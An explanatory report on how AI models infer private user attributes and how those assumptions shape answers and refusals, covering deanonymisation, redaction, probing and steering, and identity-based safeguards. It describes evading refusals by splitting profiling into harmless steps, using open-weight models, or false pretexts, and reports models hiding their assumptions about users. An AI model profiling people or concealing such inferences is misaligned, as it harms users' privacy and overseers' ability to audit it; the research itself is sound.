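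Identification also gets easier as people write more. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were right, the system found 3.1% of the users whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

A real attacker faces a further difficulty, because most anonymous accounts may have no match in the attacker's list of names. Lermen and colleagues give this formula for the share of matches that are correct:

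precision = πT / ( πT + πM + (1 − π)F )

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the list. T is the share of those accounts that the system links to the right person, and M is the share it links to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match that it links to somebody. Suppose T is 50%, and M and F are both 1%. If every account has a match, 98% of the links the system makes are right. If only one account in a hundred has a match, 33% are right, so most of the people it names are not the account's owner.

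Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find about 9% of the matchable users with 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their data can't support this estimate. In a million accounts, the system would have to find nine of the 100 users with a match while making only one wrong link among the other 999,900 accounts. The experiment included about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to establish an error rate that low.

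### Removing names and places

The usual way to make text anonymous is to delete whatever identifies the writer directly. Staab and colleagues tested this by running their set of Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that detects places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4 still inferred about 55% of locations correctly, down from about 86%.

The tool helped most where the user had more or less stated the answer. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the attributes that the labellers found easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. Removing identifiers therefore works worst on clues that people don't realise they are giving. For example, a tool that searches for place names leaves in a mention of a "hook turn", which can hint at a location without naming it.

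### Rewriting the text

Rewriting can also hide indirect clues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) chose 32 short comments from SynthPAI, each of which revealed one attribute. They told ChatGPT the attribute a model could infer and its inferred value, and asked it to rewrite the comment to prevent that inference. It succeeded half the time.

They also tested Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information in a prompt and replaces it with placeholders or vaguer words. Placeholders blocked 24% of inferences, and vaguer words blocked 12%. These percentages cover only the 78% of comments in which Rescriber detected anything, so the rates across all comments were about 19% and 9%. Rescriber is designed to remove explicit details, so this was a hard test for it.

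ChatGPT's failures suggest why it is difficult to rewrite comments to prevent such inferences. One comment described a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace, said to be an executed monarch. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch, and the model could still infer Munich. A better system could repeat the inference after each rewrite and keep editing until the inference fails. Even then, a stronger model than the one used for checking might succeed.

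Users did worse than ChatGPT at editing text to hide attributes. Wang, Taft and colleagues first asked 240 US adults which attributes a model could infer from each comment. Participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from guessing. The researchers then told them the answer, which nobody would do outside the experiment, and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. The rewrites worked 28% of the time.

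Most people reworded the comment and left the clue in place. Rewording had a reported success rate of 37%, compared with 63% to 71% for deleting the clue, replacing it with something more general or making the statement ambiguous. These rates come from a sample chosen to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so they can be used to compare the approaches but not to estimate how often each would work in practice.

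Some edits also make the chatbot's answer worse. The grandparent who asked for a silverbeet pie could leave out the royal wedding without affecting the answer, but the chatbot can use the freezing August night to work out what is in season.

### Teaching the model to refuse

In the test on the scientists' interviews, 22 of the 33 attempts ended in a refusal or produced no name. Lermen and colleagues don't report how many of these were refusals, so refusals may have protected some of the scientists.

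An attacker can avoid refusals by dividing the profiling into steps that each look harmless, such as summarising someone's comments, searching for similar profiles and ranking the results. When Lermen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro summarise the comments of about 15,000 Reddit users, they had to drop only 83 users because the model refused, and it refused because of inappropriate content in the comments, not the profiling. Attackers can also avoid refusals by running an open-weight model themselves. In Du and colleagues' test on verified Twitter accounts, Llama 3 inferred 82% of attributes correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4.

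Refusal may still be useful against casual snooping, where someone pastes in a few messages and asks who wrote them. Monitoring for accounts that profile many people and limits on bulk downloading, both suggested by Lermen and colleagues, seem more promising against large-scale profiling. These measures raise the cost of profiling, and low cost is the main advantage models have over a patient human reader.

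### How data-protection law treats inferences

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". As worded, this covers an inferred age as well as a stated one if the person is identifiable, and Staab and colleagues consider all eight of their attributes to be personal data. The regulation doesn't cover truly anonymous information, so organisations have a reason to treat text as anonymous once they have removed the names. That position is harder to defend if a model can recover the names for a few dollars. Zaman and Garimella, drawing on the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argue that the GDPR gives people far weaker protection over inferences than over data they supplied themselves. The definition alone also doesn't establish what duties a company has to a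 user when its chatbot infers something while answering and never records it.

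## Checking what the model assumes about a user, and how that changes its answers

The chatbot may have guessed the age of the grandparent who wanted a silverbeet pie, even though they never asked it to. To check, a tester has to look for a *user model*, the representation of the user that a model forms internally during a conversation.

### Reading an assumption, then changing it

The usual tool is a linear probe, like the one Anthropic uses to detect harmful content. To detect older users, for example, the tester collects conversations with users whose ages are known, records the model's activations for each, and trains the probe to separate older users from everyone else. If the activations a are (1, −2) and the probe's weights w are (0.6, 0.8), the score z = w · a is −1, which the probe converts into a probability of 0.27 that the user is older.

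An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about age, but the model might never use it. The tester therefore changes the assumption and watches the reply, by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

new activations = a + N × w

With N = 2, the activations become (2.2, −0.4), z rises to 1, and the probability rises to 0.73. If the chatbot now explains the pie differently, its assumption about the user affects what it writes.

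Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, checked what Llama 2 13B Chat assumes about a user and how that changes its answers. They studied age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to write 13,900 conversations with invented users. To read the model's assumption, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applied the probe there. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

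The unfinished sentence prompts the model to guess, so this is not a clean test of accidental profiling. A second set of probes comes closer because it read the activations at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. These probes were right 91% to 96% of the time, only two or three percentage points less often than the first set. Most of the information was therefore present before the model was prompted to guess.

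The second set also worked better for changing the assumption. For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated replies under opposite assumptions and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its assumption. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

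Some of the changes affected content as well as tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The experiment shows that a model's assumption about a user can change its answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that were likely to be affected and made large changes to the activations. The invented users may also have been easier to classify than real people.

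### What nineteen people saw on a dashboard

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displays the four assumptions beside the chat and lets the user change them. Nineteen people used it while asking for help with a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. After six turns, the assumptions about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average.

The 78% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so alike. All 19 had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. The "adult" category ran from 18 to 64, so it probably included everyone. Guessing that every participant was an adult woman with a degree would have been right about 86% of the time. The model had no information about who was taking part, so it may still have inferred a good deal, but the 78% doesn't establish that.

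Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. With eight men and eleven women, a few unusual conversations could account for much of the gap. The model also treated one man as a woman and kept suggesting dresses, although he hadn't mentioned his gender. The probe's reading was wrong about him, but it explained the suggestions. A tester needs a probe to track what the model assumes, whether or not the assumption is true.

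Eight participants were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate. Seven worried about privacy, and some of them feared that companies would use the information for targeted advertising. Five found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses about them. Participants still wanted the display, rating their wish to see it at 6.11 out of 7 on average. One said that if the user model was always there, she would prefer to see it and be able to correct it.

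Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the itinerary shrank to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The participants knew which setting they had changed and may have been looking for a difference, so their reports are more useful for deciding what to test under controlled conditions than for measuring bias.

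### Why asking the model is not enough

The invented users in the dashboard study often revealed who they were through stereotypes, so the results can't show whether the model was responding to good evidence or to clichés. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separates the two. The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each conversation, the user introduces themselves, with or without stating a demographic group, and then mentions six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypically linked to some group, like miso soup. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, so they could not learn the stereotypes from their training examples.

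When the user said nothing about race but mentioned stereotypically Asian things, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When the researchers asked the models directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the answers named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, for every model and every group.

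A tester who only asked the models what they assumed would have concluded that they assumed nothing. One likely reason is refusal training, which can stop a model from stating its guess about a user's race while leaving that guess in its activations. The study's other conversations support this explanation, because some models avoided naming a user's group even after the user had stated it. A model's failure to state an assumption is therefore poor evidence that it has none. Models are also unreliable at explaining their own answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models adjusted their recommendations to a user's apparent identity but did not report this when asked.

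Indirect questions work better than direct ones. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A tester can use questions like this on a commercial chatbot without seeing its activations. The tester runs two conversations that differ in a single cue and compares the replies.

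Probes also make mistakes. In neutral conversations, the readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", though nobody had mentioned age. Some of the 98.8% may likewise come from the probe reacting to the topic of conversation. However, a different measurement supports the same conclusion. Stereotypes also significantly shifted which group's name the model gave the highest probability of completing the unfinished sentence about the user.

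Users can't always correct a model's assumptions by stating who they are. When a user's stated gender conflicted with the stereotypes in the conversation, the probe for Llama indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In Gemma's answers to indirect questions, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct these errors by changing the model's activations, as in the dashboard study. Pushing the model towards the identity the user had stated was highly effective. When users had stated nothing, the researchers pushed the model towards "no information", but its answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This is a serious gap, because someone who hasn't mentioned their race may well want the model to assume nothing about it.

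### Answers that follow a user's politics

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT from the outside, using GPT-4o and three new accounts. They gave it four opinions typical of Republican voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, or the four opposite opinions, or none. They never named a party. They supplied the opinions through either ChatGPT's memory feature or custom instructions, which are notes a user writes once that apply to every chat. They then asked eight questions in new chats.

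Requests for recent news and scientific developments produced no clear political pattern, but broader questions did. When the Republican persona with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT's answer included church programmes and securing borders. Its answer to the equivalent Democratic persona included investment in education and pressure on governments over climate change. None of the four opinions concerned immigration or climate, so ChatGPT seems to have inferred the rest of a political profile.

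The word counts are weaker evidence. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared answers using the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of different words in both answers ÷ number of different words in either

If two answers each contain 100 distinct words and share 40 of them, their similarity is 40/160, or 0.25. With the memory feature, the Republican and Democratic personas' answers had an average similarity of 0.24. The two versions of the Republican persona, one using memory and the other custom instructions, had a similarity of 0.23. By this measure, changing the persona's politics made no more difference to the answers than switching between memory and custom instructions while keeping the politics the same.

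Chance could explain much of this variation, since ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice and the researchers asked most questions only once per persona. Repeating each question would show how much the answers vary when the user stays the same. The answer about borders is still hard to attribute to chance, because it matches the persona so specifically.

### When a refusal depends on who seems to be asking

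A false pretext, such as the customer's claim to be the bakery's new pastry chef, works by changing what the model assumes about the user. If refusals depend on those assumptions, profiling and jailbreaking are partly the same problem.

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, found that refusals by Llama 2 13B Chat depended on what the model assumed about the user. The model normally answered 39% of a set of disguised harmful requests. When the researchers changed its internal assumptions about the user's character but kept the requests the same, the rate rose as high as 52% in one condition. The model answered more often when it treated the user as altruistic than when it treated the user as selfish. Some of these assumptions also led it to interpret a dangerous request more charitably. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect with persuasion, which often made a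 harmful request register as harmless.

An ordinary chat user can't edit the model's assumptions directly, and describing the user in words had smaller effects and often made the model refuse more. The percentages also overstate the harm. An automatic judge counted any reply that began to answer or showed willingness to do so, and about a tenth of the requests had become harmless when another model disguised them. Human raters agreed only moderately (0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

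Refusals can also vary with a user's apparent identity, even when the user isn't trying to bypass them. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5. In each conversation, an invented user gave a short introduction and then made a request that the model sometimes refused. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or not.

The clearest differences concerned politics. GPT-3.5 refused to argue for conservative positions 76% of the time when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. For liberal positions, it refused conservative users 68% of the time and liberal users 40%. The more conservative an American football team's real fans were, the more the model's refusals to an invented fan of that team resembled its refusals to conservatives. The correlation was 0.42, so the fans' politics accounted for about 18%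 of the variation.

The model refused requests for forbidden information, such as how to cheat in a test, more often when users were younger, female or Asian-American. However, each group consisted of only five introductions, all written by ChatGPT, and two sets of introductions for the *same* ethnic group could also differ significantly on forbidden information. Some of the apparent effect of identity may come from the particular introductions. The researchers found no such differences for political requests, which makes those results more convincing. Li, Chen and Saphra also kept only requests that the model refused inconsistently. This makes differences easier to detect, but the gaps would be smaller across all requests.

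GPT-3.5 is long out of date. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 more recent open models, though most date from 2024 or earlier. They told each model to adopt one of 15 identities, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and gave it harmless tasks. The table shows how often models refused to rate how offensive a text was, first averaged over the identities and then with no identity assigned.

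| Model | With an identity | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0% |

The effect of the assigned identity nearly disappeared in the newest Llama and Qwen models, but it appeared in Gemma 2 after barely showing in the first Gemma. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the influence of identity, because the choice of model and task mattered so much. Their conclusion is fair on average, but in Gemma 2 9B the assigned identity accounted for almost every refusal.

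The study assigned the identity to the model rather than to the user, so it is not a direct replication. A model may decline to speak as a Black person and still give Black users the same help as everyone else. Still, the results suggest that developers should test each new version, since the problem can return.

OpenAI runs a related test on GPT-5.6. An invented user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates whether the replies differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. The test uses over 600 prompts chosen because an older model often gave biased replies to them, so its scores overstate the bias in typical use. It doesn't measure refusals, so it could miss a model that gives no stereotyped replies but refuses Ashley more often than Brian. A tester could check this by sending the same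 borderline requests under both names and counting the refusals.

### Safeguards that profile on purpose

Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that a model's decision to answer a dangerous request should not depend on the user's attributes. Their argument is persuasive for an apparent personality or a favourite team, but less so for age or profession, which can legitimately change what a good answer is. Some of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 therefore depend on who the user is or what they have done before.

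**Age prediction** estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. ChatGPT places further limits on sexual content and gore for users the system classifies as probably under 18. A child and an adult can send the same message, so without an estimate OpenAI would have to restrict adults as if they were children, expose children to adult material, or ask everyone for proof of age. Estimating age may invade privacy less than requiring documents from every user.

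With **account-level enforcement**, OpenAI looks for signs of misuse across a user's conversations, so it can catch a harmful task split between chats. An account that crosses a risk threshold can go to a more detailed automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, limit its access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or ban it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

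**Identity-checked access** deals with the false pretext most directly. Security researchers who verify their identity can get help with defensive work, such as analysing malware, that the standard safeguards may block. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security to keep access to the models most capable at cybersecurity, which makes it harder for an impostor to use a stolen account.

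All three safeguards reduce users' privacy. Age prediction has to assess adults too, because users can't be sorted into adults and children until their ages have been estimated. Account review connects conversations that a user may have thought of as separate, and a stranger may read some of them. Identity checks attach a real name to an account that may contain questions about illness, debt or a failing marriage, so a leak would do more damage.

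Even so, verifying a user's identity is in some ways less intrusive than inferring it, because the user knows what they have handed over and can choose not to take part. Users may not know that a hidden estimate exists or what it relies on.

### What a wrong classification costs

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes across a large number of people. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. Its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. It would also miss 10,000 minors, who would get the adult version.

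An adult whom the service treats as a child loses access to some content and may feel insulted. Letting adults prove their age could fix this, but those the system misjudged would have to give up more privacy than everyone else. The system may also misjudge some groups more often than others. For example, an age predictor that relied on topics could mistake a teacher who often discusses homework for a pupil. The drift towards "child" in Llama and Gemma shows that a model's internal estimate of a user's age can be wrong even without such clues, although OpenAI's age predictor may not make the same error.

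The proportions are worse for account review because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and the system flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of the others. It would flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, or about eleven for every attacker it caught. It might be acceptable to monitor all the flagged accounts more closely, but not to ban them all. OpenAI's range of responses is therefore sensible, as long as the harshest ones require much stronger evidence than the first flag. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

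Identity checks produce fewer errors of this kind, but they can exclude people without the right credentials who have good reasons for asking. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, so an independent researcher can't join alone. OpenAI is also restricting access in countries it considers high-risk, which affects honest researchers there.

Users can most easily correct such mistakes when they can see the classification and challenge it. The man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could look at the dashboard, see that the model had assumed he was a woman, and change the setting. If an ordinary chatbot refuses a request because of a similar assumption, the user sees only the refusal and cannot know that another user would have received an answer.
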